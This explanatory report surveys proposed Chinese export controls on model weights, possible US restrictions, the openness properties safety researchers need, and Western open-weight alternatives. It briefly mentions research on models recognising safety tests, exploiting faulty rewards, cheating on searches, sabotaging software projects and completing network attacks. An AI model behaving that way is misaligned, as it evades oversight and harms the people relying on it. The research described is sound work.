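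Chinese developers have continued to release new weights. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was available for download by October 22, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B after the public comment period on the draft ended on November 15. The ministries do not appear to have published a final catalogue by early December.

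### Which models are over the thresholds?

The models that safety researchers use most are far below the two numerical limits. For a model that uses all its weights for every token, a common estimate of the computation needed for pretraining is

C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from about two operations per weight to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Qwen3-32B has 32.8 billion weights, and Alibaba trained it on about 36 trillion tokens, so

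C ≈ 6 × (32.8 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 7 × 10²⁴.

This is about one-fourteenth of the limit. A model of this kind trained on the same amount of text would need about 460 billion weights to reach the limit.

For a model that uses only some of its weights for each token, N is the number it uses. DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model with R1, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens.

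| Model | Total weights | Estimated pretraining operations | Over the size limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.2 billion | 2 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Qwen3-32B | 32.8 billion | 7 × 10²⁴ | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Not estimated | Yes |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 or 3.5 trillion | Not estimated | Yes |

Most accounts give Qwen3.8-Max 2.4 trillion weights, but *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里* (2026), on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体 (TMTPost), gives 3.5 trillion for Qwen3.8. Both figures are over the limit. The draft would not control the weights of Qwen3.8-Max or Kimi K3, because they are already public, but it would apply to a successor of similar size.

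Chinese developers will probably reach the draft's size limit before its computation limit of 10²⁶ operations. Training a model with 2.4 trillion weights, 60 billion of them used for each token, on 40 trillion tokens would take about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations. That is about a seventh of the computation limit, but the draft would still cover the model because of its size. Qwen4-35B-A3B is far below both limits. It uses 3 billion weights per token, so Alibaba would have to train it on more than 5,000 trillion tokens to reach the computation limit.

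The ranking test is harder to predict because a model's rank depends on which other models are available and how the list is made. If a ranking includes only each company's best model, a Chinese model can reach the top ten more easily than if several versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini take separate places. DeepSeek-R1 would probably have met this test in January 2025, although it was far below the other two limits. The test could therefore delay another release as important to researchers as R1, but it is unlikely to affect a general-purpose model with 8 or 32 billion weights.

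The ministry plans to remove technology from the catalogue as it becomes outdated, according to CCTV News (央视新闻), so a model covered at its release may not stay covered. A company that still wanted to publish an older flagship could then do so without a licence.

The restriction on "important data" is the part of the draft most likely to affect small models. Chinese law uses the term for data that could endanger national security or the public interest if leaked. Ordinary web pages shouldn't count, but Alibaba doesn't publish its training data, so outsiders can't check. If the rule did apply to a new small Qwen model, publishing the weights would presumably still qualify for an automatic licence.

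### What might make Beijing go further?

A serious incident could change the Chinese government's view of open-weight releases faster than gradual improvements in the models. Webster doubts that political dissent would prompt the change, though foreign commentators often suggest it. The authorities already monitor Chinese platforms closely, and anyone trying to reach a large audience would be easy to trace. The largest models also need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity.

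Cyberattacks are a more likely reason for China to restrict access. If criminals used a Chinese model to attack important systems in China, officials might decide that publishing such models had become too dangerous. An attack abroad could also damage China's reputation. But a formidable attacker also needs skilled people and a lot of computing power, and the states that have both can already attack China in other ways. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang much the same, adding that the United States, which does have the computing power, already has stronger models.

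Evidence that a model could help someone make a biological weapon might also lead to new controls. Huang Li, a Chinese scholar, has proposed a list of models that developers may not publish, including any whose weights would help people make biological or chemical weapons or find security flaws. Such a ban could cover quite small specialised models. Officials also have less drastic options, such as requiring developers to leave dangerous material out of training data or strengthen refusal training.

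Chinese officials may feel they have time to decide whether to restrict open releases. Webster puts the best open Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones, so any new danger will probably appear in an American model first. Beijing could then block a particular Chinese release before it happens. But a ban could also come with little warning, prompted by an incident involving an American model that safety researchers outside the company never had access to.

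CNAS raises the separate problem that nobody can yet measure dangerous capabilities reliably. Officials could therefore approve a model that turns out to be dangerous, or hold back one that would have been harmless and useful for research. The numbers of weights and operations are easy to check, but they only roughly indicate what a model can do.

### What could the United States restrict?

The Commerce Department's Entity List, the measure people discuss most often, would do little to stop downloads. It bars people from sending certain American goods, software or technology to listed foreign organisations without a licence, but it does not restrict what those organisations publish. The department added Z.ai to the list in January 2025, and CAISI, part of the same department, has since run and tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

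In June 2026 the department put off adding more than a hundred Chinese companies to the list, according to *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a weekly bulletin from a Shenzhen trade office, 深圳市商务发展促进中心. If it listed Alibaba or DeepSeek, American researchers could still download the company's published weights, but they might need a licence to send the company unpublished code or technical help. A listing could have a larger indirect effect by making it harder for the company to buy equipment to train its next models.

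Cheung and Wang write that the US government has no legal tool for controlling model weights. The Biden administration did issue a rule in January 2025 that required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration withdrew the rule two days before companies had to comply.

However, this history concerns exports, and the Commerce Department has a separate power over imported technology. Under a 2019 executive order, it can prohibit transactions involving technology from countries it considers adversaries. In 2024 it used this power to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States or updating it for American customers. People who already had the software could legally keep using it.

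The same power might not legally extend to free downloads. The executive order rests on a law that doesn't let the president restrict imports of "informational materials", and federal courts relied partly on that exception when they blocked restrictions on TikTok in 2020. Lawyers could argue over whether model weights, which are files of numbers used to generate text, are information, a product or both.

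Congress could restrict access with a new law. Cheung and Wang note that by July 2026, people in Washington were discussing labels that would show where a model came from and bans on open-weight models from particular countries. In January 2025, days after the release of R1, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would have prohibited the import of AI technology developed in China, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison for deliberate violations. Congress has not passed the bill, but its wording was broad enough to cover a student who downloads Qwen for an interpretability project.

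Restrictions on government use are more likely and would affect fewer researchers. The No Adversarial AI Act, introduced in June 2025, would keep federal agencies from buying or using Chinese AI but allow exceptions for research. In November 2026 the two House committees that investigated Chinese models recommended barring those models from federal contract work. The effect on universities would depend largely on whether Congress applied such a rule to grants as well as contracts. Federal grants pay for a large share of American academic research, so a condition on grants could have almost the same effect as a general ban.

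American law has less influence over researchers in other countries, but many of them download weights from Hugging Face, an American company. If Congress barred it from hosting Chinese models, a group in London or Toronto would have to get them from another source, such as Alibaba's ModelScope. The files would be the same, but links in papers to the Hugging Face repositories would break, and software that downloads from them would have to be changed.

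### What would a cut-off take away?

Neither a company nor a government can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Qwen3's Apache 2.0 licence also grants irrevocable copyright permission, so Alibaba could change the terms for its next model but not for copies of Qwen3. Storage isn't a serious obstacle, since at two bytes per weight, the six post-trained Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion weights take up about 120 gigabytes together.

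The possible restrictions would affect researchers in different ways.

| Restriction | Existing copies | New small models | New large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba closes only its flagships | Unaffected | Continue | Online service only |
| China enforces the draft as written | Unaffected | Mostly unaffected | Automatic licence for open releases |
| China bars open release of top models | Unaffected | Probably continue | No weights |
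| US bars Chinese models from federal contracts | Off limits for that work | Off limits for that work | Off limits for that work |
| US bans imports of Chinese models | Depends on the law | Unavailable to Americans | Unavailable to Americans |

Online services are much easier to cut off than downloaded weights. RANE reports that on June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A foreign researcher in the middle of an experiment on either model could not have kept a copy. If Alibaba had stopped publishing models that day, a group running Qwen3-32B on its own server could have kept using it.

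Old weights are enough for a lot of research, such as Haseeb and Tahir's study of emergent misalignment. Researchers who want to repeat an earlier result need the old version anyway.

The loss would be greater for research on how models are changing. In Domingues and colleagues' experiments, harmful fine-tuning barely affected the newest Qwen model. Without that model, they could have overestimated how much such fine-tuning affects current versions of Qwen. A group with only 2025 models would have missed much of the recent rise in Chinese models' ability to recognise safety tests. Model organisms built on old weights would also become less like the systems they are supposed to represent over time.

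Researchers can prepare for a cut-off by keeping their own copies of the base and post-trained models, along with the tokenizer, configuration, chat template, licence and commit hash. They can also save a working version of the software, because later versions may stop supporting old models. A cut-off would probably take a year or two to have serious effects, because models can stay popular long after release. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was still the most downloaded model of its size in May 2026, almost two years after its release.

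## What makes an open model good enough for research?

Saved copies of Qwen3-32B will keep working, but they don't include the training data or checkpoints from earlier in training, which some experiments require. Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models*, an August 2025 appeal for American investment in open models, calls for training data, intermediate checkpoints, base models, training code and permissive licences. It also calls for a range of sizes and performance close to the best available. Safety researchers often need readable reasoning traces, tools for examining activations, and files that stay available for years.

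### What each property makes possible

| Property | What it lets researchers do | A study that depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | See what post-training added | *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* traced backtracking to the base model |
| Intermediate checkpoints | See when a behaviour appeared | *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* dated persona vectors to early in OLMo 3's pretraining |
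| Searchable training data | Check what the model has already seen | Ettinger and colleagues removed overlap between OLMo 3's training stages |
| Documented post-training | Know what the developer taught deliberately | Rager and colleagues checked their list of forbidden subjects against Tülu 3's safety data |
| Several sizes | Test whether an effect grows with the model | Schreiber and Goldstein linked emergent misalignment to size |
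| Visible reasoning traces | Test which steps affect the answer | Bogdan and colleagues replaced traces sentence by sentence |
| Permissive licence | Publish altered versions for others to test | Naseh and colleagues compared R1 with Perplexity's retrained version |
| Interpretability tools | Look for concepts inside the model | Goodfire steered R1 with features from its autoencoders |
| Capability near the frontier | Study behaviour that weak models can't produce | CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute saw Kimi K3 complete a 32-step network attack |
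| Stable hosting | Reuse or recheck an old model | Haseeb and Tahir ran a 2024 Qwen model in 2026 |

Researchers outside Alibaba cannot run some experiments on Qwen3 because Alibaba did not release the base versions of the 32B model or the largest one, Qwen3-235B. Interconnects first missed this omission, then described it as important for research. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, Qwen3-235B was one of only two open models that became consistently misaligned after training on insecure code. Outside researchers cannot repeat the experiment on its base model to find out whether post-training made it susceptible.

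Alibaba has continued to publish some base models. One is Qwen3.5-0.8B-Base, a small model that has only been pretrained, and Qwen lists fine-tuning among its intended uses. But Qwen's page for the newer Qwen3.8 27B offers post-trained weights and mentions no base version.

The choice of sizes has also narrowed. According to Qwen's list of releases, Qwen3.5 came in eight sizes. Five of those models, with 0.8 to 27 billion weights, use all their weights for every token. Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8 came in two sizes each, and the two Qwen3.8 models have 27 billion and 2.4 trillion weights. A researcher who wants to test how size affects models that fit on one processor therefore has to use the older Qwen3.5 or Qwen3.

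A model's name can understate its size. Qwen4-35B-A3B has 35 billion weights in its language model, but Qwen's page on Hugging Face lists a total of 57 billion. Much of the difference is probably the "n-gram embeddings" that TechNode describes, which are numbers stored for short sequences of tokens. At two bytes per weight, all 57 billion weights take up about 114 gigabytes, so the model does not fit on one 80-gigabyte processor unless researchers compress it or move part of it to ordinary memory.

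The newer Qwen models make reasoning easier to study. Qwen3.8 27B writes a reasoning trace by default, but users can turn this off or choose one of three levels of effort. Researchers can therefore vary the amount of reasoning without changing the weights. The model also keeps traces from earlier turns in a conversation unless the user changes a setting. These traces could influence later answers, so a study with multi-turn conversations should report which setting it used.

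### Three measures of openness

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, defines open-source AI as a system that anyone may use, study, modify and share for any purpose. The developer must release the weights and all the code used to train and run the model. It must also describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It doesn't have to publish the data, but it must list the public sources and the ones people can buy. The definition mentions intermediate checkpoints only as an example of what a release might include.

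The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* acknowledges that some people reject the rule on data because they believe only full access to training data makes a system reproducible, transparent and secure. It answers that requiring full access would limit open-source AI to a tiny niche of models trained entirely on open data. That concern is reasonable for, say, a medical model trained on patient records, but a safety researcher can't determine from a description of the data whether a particular test question was included.

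*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) sets a higher standard for the best releases. It distinguishes completeness, or how much of the project the developer released, from openness, which depends on the licences. It has 17 components and three classes. The lowest class requires the final weights and basic documentation, and the middle one adds the code for training and testing. The highest, called open science, also requires the datasets and intermediate checkpoints. The Open Source Initiative's 2024 draft definition used 11 of the framework's components, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024).

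White and colleagues judge a release by how complete it is and how permissive its licence is, and a release can do well on one measure and badly on the other. They class the early language model BLOOM as "source-available" because its licence restricts how people may use it, while GPT-J, under Apache 2.0, counts as open. Qwen3.8 27B has a fully permissive licence but is very incomplete. Completeness matters far more to someone who wants to trace where a behaviour came from.

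The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 indicators. The latest edition, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), covers 13 companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek for the first time. The table gives some of the scores, with the models that Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists for each company.

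| Company | Country | Model assessed | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | United States | Granite 3.3 | 95 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek-R1 | 32 |
| Meta | United States | Llama 4 | 31 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3 | 26 |
| Mistral | France | Mistral Medium 3 | 18 |
| xAI | United States | Grok 3 | 14 |

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. In 2024, Meta scored 60 and Mistral 55 (Stanford University, 2025). Part of the fall comes from stricter criteria, as *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) added indicators on data acquisition, model use and monitoring.

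As a group, the five companies with open weights outscored the eight without them, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged only about 30. A company can publish a model's weights without explaining how it made the model.

However, the scores are a poor guide to choosing a research model. Many indicators, such as those on environmental impact, have little to do with experiments. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that ten of the companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, disclosed none of the key environmental information. Neither Chinese company submitted a report, so the Stanford team collected the information itself and may have missed some. The index also leaves out Nvidia and the Allen Institute, which publish much more training data than most developers.

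### Tools that work on only one model

Researchers may stay with an older model because someone has already built interpretability tools for it. The largest sets of tools consist of sparse autoencoders, the networks that Goodfire used to break R1's activations down into features. If x is an activation, a simple autoencoder calculates

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁) and x̂ = W₂f + b₂,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list of features, f, is much longer than x, but training pushes most of its entries to zero. It does this by minimising

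‖x − x̂‖² + λΣfᵢ.

A sparse autoencoder's training loss penalises errors in reconstructing the model's activations and the use of many features at once. If a feature is active mainly on text about deception, a researcher can check whether it is also active when the model gives a false answer, then turn it down and see whether the answer changes. A feature's name is still only a hypothesis about what it represents.

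One autoencoder covers one place in one model, so a full set takes a lot of computation and storage. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, and each activation between them is a list of 4,096 numbers. An autoencoder with 65,536 features would have about 537 million weights. Covering three places in every layer would take 108 autoencoders with 58 billion weights in total, seven times as many as Qwen3-8B itself. If a group trained each one on four billion tokens and stored the activations at two bytes per number, it would need about 3.5 petabytes. It could avoid most of that storage by computing the activations during training, but it would then have to run the model again whenever it wanted to retrain an autoencoder.

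Google DeepMind has trained autoencoders for its Gemma models. Gemma Scope, released in 2024, has more than 400 of them for Gemma 2 models, and training them involved more than 20 petabytes of activations. Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, covers Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion weights and involved about 110 petabytes. A university group can download these autoencoders and start work the same day. Researchers mainly at Fudan University in Shanghai trained Llama Scope, a set of 256 autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B.

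Researchers can study Qwen3 with circuit-tracer, an open-source program for following a model's computation from one feature to the next. It works with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input. Transcoders are available for Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion weights, so researchers can compare models of different sizes.

These tools need retraining for each new generation of models, and design changes can create further problems. In Qwen3.8 27B, only 16 of the 64 layers use ordinary attention. The other 48 use Gated DeltaNet, which carries information forward in a compressed running memory. Methods that look for important attention heads, such as the one Haseeb and Tahir used on Qwen2.5, would miss whatever those 48 layers do to move information between tokens. Armstrong and colleagues' method of transferring tools between models could reduce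 retraining somewhat, but a researcher would still have to check that each transferred feature meant the same thing in the new model.

### Six releases compared

The table compares one release from each of six families. Gemma 4 is newer than Gemma 3, but Gemma Scope 2 was built for Gemma 3.

| Property | Qwen3.8 27B | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Gemma 3 27B | gpt-oss-120b | Nemotron 3 Nano | OLMo 3 32B |
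|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | August 2026 | April 2026 | March 2025 | August 2025 | December 2025 | November 2025 |
| Base model | None listed | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Intermediate checkpoints | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Training data | No | No | No | No | Much of it | Yes |
| Post-training | Not described | Partly described | Partly described | Partly described | Recipes and much of the data | Code, data and checkpoints |
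| Sizes in the generation | 27B, 2.4T | 284B, 1.6T | Five, up to 27B | 20B, 120B | Three announced | 7B, 32B |
| Reasoning traces | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | MIT | Google's own terms | Apache 2.0 | Nvidia's own terms | Apache 2.0 |
| Interpretability tools | Mostly for older Qwens | Mostly for R1 | Full set | Some | Few | Few autoencoders, but a search tool for the data |

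All six are on Hugging Face, so they don't differ in hosting. The Allen Institute's search tool, OlmoTrace, makes OLMo 3's training data easier to use by finding passages that match the model's output word for word. A match doesn't prove that the passage caused the output, but it gives researchers somewhere to start.

DeepSeek's models are better for research than its transparency score suggests. The V4 paper includes details of the training data and distillation, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. A newsletter reposted by 4o4 AI says DeepSeek also released base versions, which developers very rarely do for models this large. The newer DeepSeek V4.1-Flash has the same MIT licence.

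DeepSeek's base models are available in principle, but most university groups lack the hardware to retrain them. In *DeepSeek V4*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) gives V4-Flash's download size as 160 gigabytes, or little more than half a byte per weight. A group that converted the weights to two bytes each for fine-tuning would need about 570 gigabytes before it stored anything else. The other DeepSeek V4 model is far larger.

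gpt-oss has no base model but has an advantage for research on monitoring. OpenAI states that it put no direct supervision on the model's reasoning traces, whereas DeepSeek rewarded R1 for harmless ones. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's statement, because the company didn't publish its post-training data.

### Documentation or capability

The best-documented models have usually not been the most capable. IBM's Granite models, which earned the top transparency score, are mainly small models for business use. Qwen3.8-Max ranked second among open models and fifth overall on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from several tests. But its training data and methods are undisclosed, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

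Alibaba's smaller model, Qwen3.8 27B, is also strong. In the company's own tests, it scored 61.7% on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test, compared with 53.4% for Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from earlier in 2026. The comparison is not quite fair, because Alibaba corrected faulty tasks when testing the other models but used Anthropic's published score for Opus. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Opus scored higher, 40.0% to 30.8%.

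Part of the conflict comes from the data. A developer that intends to publish its training text has to leave out material it can't legally redistribute, and a commercial developer may not want competitors to copy its choices. Developers of fully open models also usually have much less money. Neither problem prevents a company from publishing base models or checkpoints, which don't reveal the text directly. DeepSeek V4 came with base versions and still ranked second among open reasoning models in April 2026, so a capable model can be reasonably well equipped for research. No developer has yet released a model that capable along with its complete training data.

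The right compromise depends on the question:

- To find out where a behaviour came from, researchers need checkpoints and data, so OLMo is the best choice even though stronger models exist.
- To identify the features involved in a behaviour, Gemma 3 saves the most work. Qwen3 is a good second family because it has transcoders for several sizes.
- To test whether reasoning traces are reliable enough for monitoring, researchers need a model whose traces the developer hasn't trained to look harmless. gpt-oss and R1-Zero fit best.
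- To measure dangerous abilities, or how often a model recognises a test, they need the most capable weights they can run, even if the developer documented them poorly.

Researchers can sometimes measure an effect in a recent Qwen model and then look for its origin in OLMo. This works for refusals and persona vectors, which occur in both. It fails if OLMo is too weak to show the behaviour, which is most likely for long cyberattacks or skilled deception. Researchers can then study the behaviour and the activations behind it in a capable Chinese model, but they can't search its training data for the cause.

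## Are there Western models that could take over?

Western models could already replace Qwen in many safety experiments, especially those that use a model small enough to run on one processor. Two Western families, OLMo and Apertus, also come with their training data, which Alibaba doesn't publish for Qwen. The West is weaker in large open-weight models. Amazon released the best American one on December 1, 2026, and it was about three months behind the best Chinese one.

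### The calls for an American alternative

Nathan Lambert, who helped build OLMo, started the best-known campaign for American open models. He first called it the American DeepSeek Project, then renamed it ATOM, for American Truly Open Models, in August 2025. In his newsletter, Interconnects, he argued that the United States needs at least one lab, and preferably several, training open models on 10,000 or more leading chips. By his count, at least five Chinese labs already had open models that matched or beat the best American one.

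At $2 per processor-hour, the price Ettinger and colleagues assumed for OLMo 3, each lab's computing would cost about

10,000 × 8,760 hours × $2 ≈ $175 million

a year, before salaries. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) trained the larger OLMo 3 model in 56 days on about a tenth as many processors. Lambert wanted more because he was aiming for models with 200 to 600 billion weights or more, like the leading open models of 2025, and because a lab needs to run experiments alongside its main training run. He thought that dividing the money among many small projects would not produce a leading model.

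The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, endorsed open models as valuable for business and academic research and proposed giving start-ups and academics better access to computing. It left developers to decide whether to publish weights. Lambert welcomed the change of tone but wrote that the United States was still a long way from producing the models.

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee found that the United States had no open-weight alternative to Chinese models at the price and performance that companies wanted. Their first recommendation was to build one. They compared Chinese models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment.

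These proposals combine an argument about research with one about national competition. Lambert pointed out that American researchers lacked a strong model whose development they fully understood, and that they had used Qwen for most of their work on reinforcement learning with checkable answers. The experiments with useless rewards show how much this can matter. The concerns about national competition, including market share, influence abroad and dependence on a rival, give a researcher in London or Zurich little reason to change models.

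The two arguments also support building different models. To win customers from Alibaba and DeepSeek, an American company needs a large model that is cheap to run and good at office work and programming. Most safety groups would benefit more from small models with base versions, checkpoints and published data. Ai2 has shown that a non-profit can produce these. The aims overlap in research on dangerous abilities, because safety groups need capable models to study them. Developers also often make good small models by distilling large ones, so a lab that could build only small models might fall behind on those too.

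### Models that fit on one processor

The table lists recent Western families with at least one model that fits on a single 80-gigabyte processor at two bytes per weight.

| Family | Developer | Released | Sizes | What the developer published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | OpenAI, United States | August 2025 | 20B, 120B | Post-trained weights |
| Apertus | Public consortium, Switzerland | September 2025 | 8B, 70B | Weights, data and code |
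| OLMo 3 | Ai2, United States | November 2025 | 7B, 32B | Weights, data, code and checkpoints |
| Ministral 3 | Mistral, France | December 2025 | 3B, 8B, 14B | Base and post-trained weights |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Nvidia, United States | December 2025 | About 30B | Weights and much of the data |
| Gemma 4 | Google, United States | April 2026 | Several, including 31B | Weights |
| Muse Glimmer | Meta, United States | August 2026 | About 30B | Weights |

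Google improved its terms with Gemma 4, which has the standard Apache 2.0 licence. Willison quoted Lambert's complaint from May 2025 that the restrictive licences of Llama and Gemma could make companies' IT departments reject them, which left an opening for other Western developers. The terms for the first three generations of Gemma even allow Google to restrict use remotely, according to *Open Language Models*, Lambert's 2026 guest lecture for an AI safety course at Harvard. Google can't switch off a copy on a university server, but a lawyer might still object to the clause. Researchers who want the ready-made interpretability tools of Gemma Scope 2 still have to use Gemma 3 under the old terms.

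OpenAI does not seem to have released another major open model since gpt-oss. Lambert's timeline of important open-weight releases, which runs to August 2026, includes no later one from the company. Nvidia announced Nemotron 4 on December 1, 2026, but the first model, Nemotron 4 Super, is not due until early 2027, according to 杨 (2026), *英伟达发布 Nemotron 4 Super 开源模型*, an article on the Chinese technology site DoNews. Nvidia is developing the series with Mistral and other companies. An eight-billion-weight model, Nemotron 3.5 Decision, is due in mid-December. Its size suits a university group, but Nvidia designed it for quick decisions such as sorting customer-service requests, so it may be a poor stand-in for a general assistant.

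Ai2 has gone a year without a full successor to OLMo 3, which is still the newest fully open model on Lambert's list of key research models. It has continued to publish more specialised work, presenting two other language models, Olmo Hybrid and Bolmo, in October 2026 and beginning a week of fully open releases on November 30. These included a research agent with four billion weights, which *Introducing DR Tulu 2* describes as trained entirely in simulated search environments. Ai2 published the agent's code and data as well as its weights, so a group studying how agents learn to cheat on searches could examine and change the training itself, which is rarely possible with a company's agent.

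Apertus shows that a government-backed project can do the same outside the United States. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a Swiss public consortium trained the model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. Releasing all three is still unusual. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none provided the training-data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

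### The large models

Western companies released several large open models in 2026. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Arcee AI, an American start-up, began publishing versions of its 400-billion-parameter Trinity Large on January 27. Most of the others came in the autumn. Reflection AI introduced Beam on October 5, Meta followed with Muse Spark Open on October 15, and Thinking Machines announced Inkling 2 Small on November 5.

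Amazon's Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion weights, came out after the company had closed its AGI lab in July. In *Podcast #21* (Lambert, 2026), Lambert's co-host Florian Brand said that nobody had expected another model from Amazon. Ergo has an acceptable use policy, and its licence requires some companies to share revenue.

Amazon (2026) compared Ergo with other open and closed models. The table covers three of the tests: DeepSWE, a public programming test; Amazon's private set of very long software tasks; and Terminal-Bench Science, in which agents do scientific computing.

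| Model | Country | DeepSWE | Very long tasks | Terminal-Bench Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 77.9 | 13.1 | 35.7 |
| Ergo | United States | 74.2 | 20.5 | 21.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | China | 69.5 | 9.7 | 5.7 |
| Inkling 2 Small | United States | 67.3 | 6.0 | 2.9 |
| Mistral Large 4 | France | 59.1 | 7.5 | 3.1 |
| Muse Spark Open | United States | 56.6 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Beam | United States | 42.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
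| Nemotron 3 Ultra | United States | 3.7 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | United States | 71.3 | 60.1 | 61.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | United States | 71.2 | 44.9 | 67.9 |

Amazon ran most of these tests and chose which ones to report, so the small differences between Ergo and Kimi mean little. The differences between tests are more informative, and a single ranking would hide them. On DeepSWE, the best open models beat both closed ones, but on the very long tasks even Ergo got less than half of GPT-6 Astra's score. Nemotron 3 Ultra did very badly as a programming agent but scored 78.7 on GDPval-AA, a test of professional work on which Ergo scored 86.2.

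### How many months behind?

Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, converted such scores into time. Let s be an open model's score and τ(s) the first day on which any publicly available closed model scored at least s. The open model's lag on day t is then

L = t − τ(s).

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. These were the results on December 3, 2026:

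| Model | Score | Closed model that reached it first | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, best open model | 337 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 93 days |
| Ergo, best American open model | 323 | Claude Fable 5 | 177 days |

By this definition, an open model's lag grows by one day every day. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot AI published its weights on November 4, and it will keep growing until someone releases a better open model. The difference between Kimi's lag and Ergo's is more stable. It is the 84 days between the releases of the two Claude models that first reached their scores, so the gap of "about three months" partly reflects how often Anthropic releases a model. Ergo scored 14 points below Kimi, and Kimi scored 31 points below the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2.

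The new American models have narrowed the gap with China, but they have not brought American open weights as close to the frontier as Llama was in 2024. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when Meta released it, while Ergo was 175 days behind at release.

Other measures give somewhat larger gaps for open models in general. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on those with private questions. Developers may have trained on the public questions or similar ones, so public benchmarks probably understate the lag. Raschka notes that the companies may also have had better closed models that they had not yet released.

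### What the gap means for safety experiments

The gap between Kimi and Ergo matters little to most safety groups because they can't run either model. At two bytes per weight, Ergo takes up 2.2 terabytes, so a group would need 28 processors with 80 gigabytes each just to hold it. Amazon also optimised Ergo for its own chips. Standard software can run it on other chips, but Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that it was unclear how easy this would initially be.

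Comparing small models is more useful, because models with fewer than ten billion weights accounted for about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. In their top ten for models with seven to nine billion weights, every Western model was a version of Llama or Mistral from 2024 or earlier. In the next size class, up to 50 billion weights, a newer Western model, gpt-oss-20b, was already in first place. It had 68.3 million downloads by May 2026, compared with 37.6 million for the leading Qwen model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. However, gpt-oss-20b has no base version.

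Steering a model or extracting a persona vector doesn't require the strongest eight-billion-parameter model available. Ability matters more when the behaviour being studied is difficult. Llama-3.1-8B did not learn to exploit a faulty reward, and it may have been too weak to do so. A Western substitute a year or two older than the Qwen model it replaced could fail in the same way. A model's age can also affect results in other ways. In Domingues and colleagues' study, harmful fine-tuning had much less effect on the 2026 models than on the earlier ones.

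At the frontier, the effect of switching depends on the experiment. Going by Amazon's results, someone studying whether agents can sabotage very long software projects would lose nothing by choosing Ergo over Kimi. The main problem would be that both are much weaker than the closed models companies use for such projects. Someone studying risks from automated science would have a better reason to choose Kimi.

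### Are safety researchers switching?

No one has counted the models used in safety papers, so only individual studies can suggest an answer. Several 2026 studies used Western models for their main experiments. Tang and colleagues studied subliminal learning in OLMo and Pythia, Szablewski and colleagues built model organisms on OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, and Reblitz-Richardson ran the most thorough causal test of refusal on OLMo 3. They chose these models because they needed checkpoints or published training data, or wanted to compare the results of different training methods.

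Other researchers stayed with Qwen in the same year. Donnelly and colleagues chose Qwen3.5-27B for their work on evaluation awareness, and Haseeb and Tahir used a Qwen model from 2024. In a Harvard lecture in October, Lambert listed open-weight models used for research. His list contains four Meta releases up to Llama 3.1, and every entry after that is a version of Qwen.

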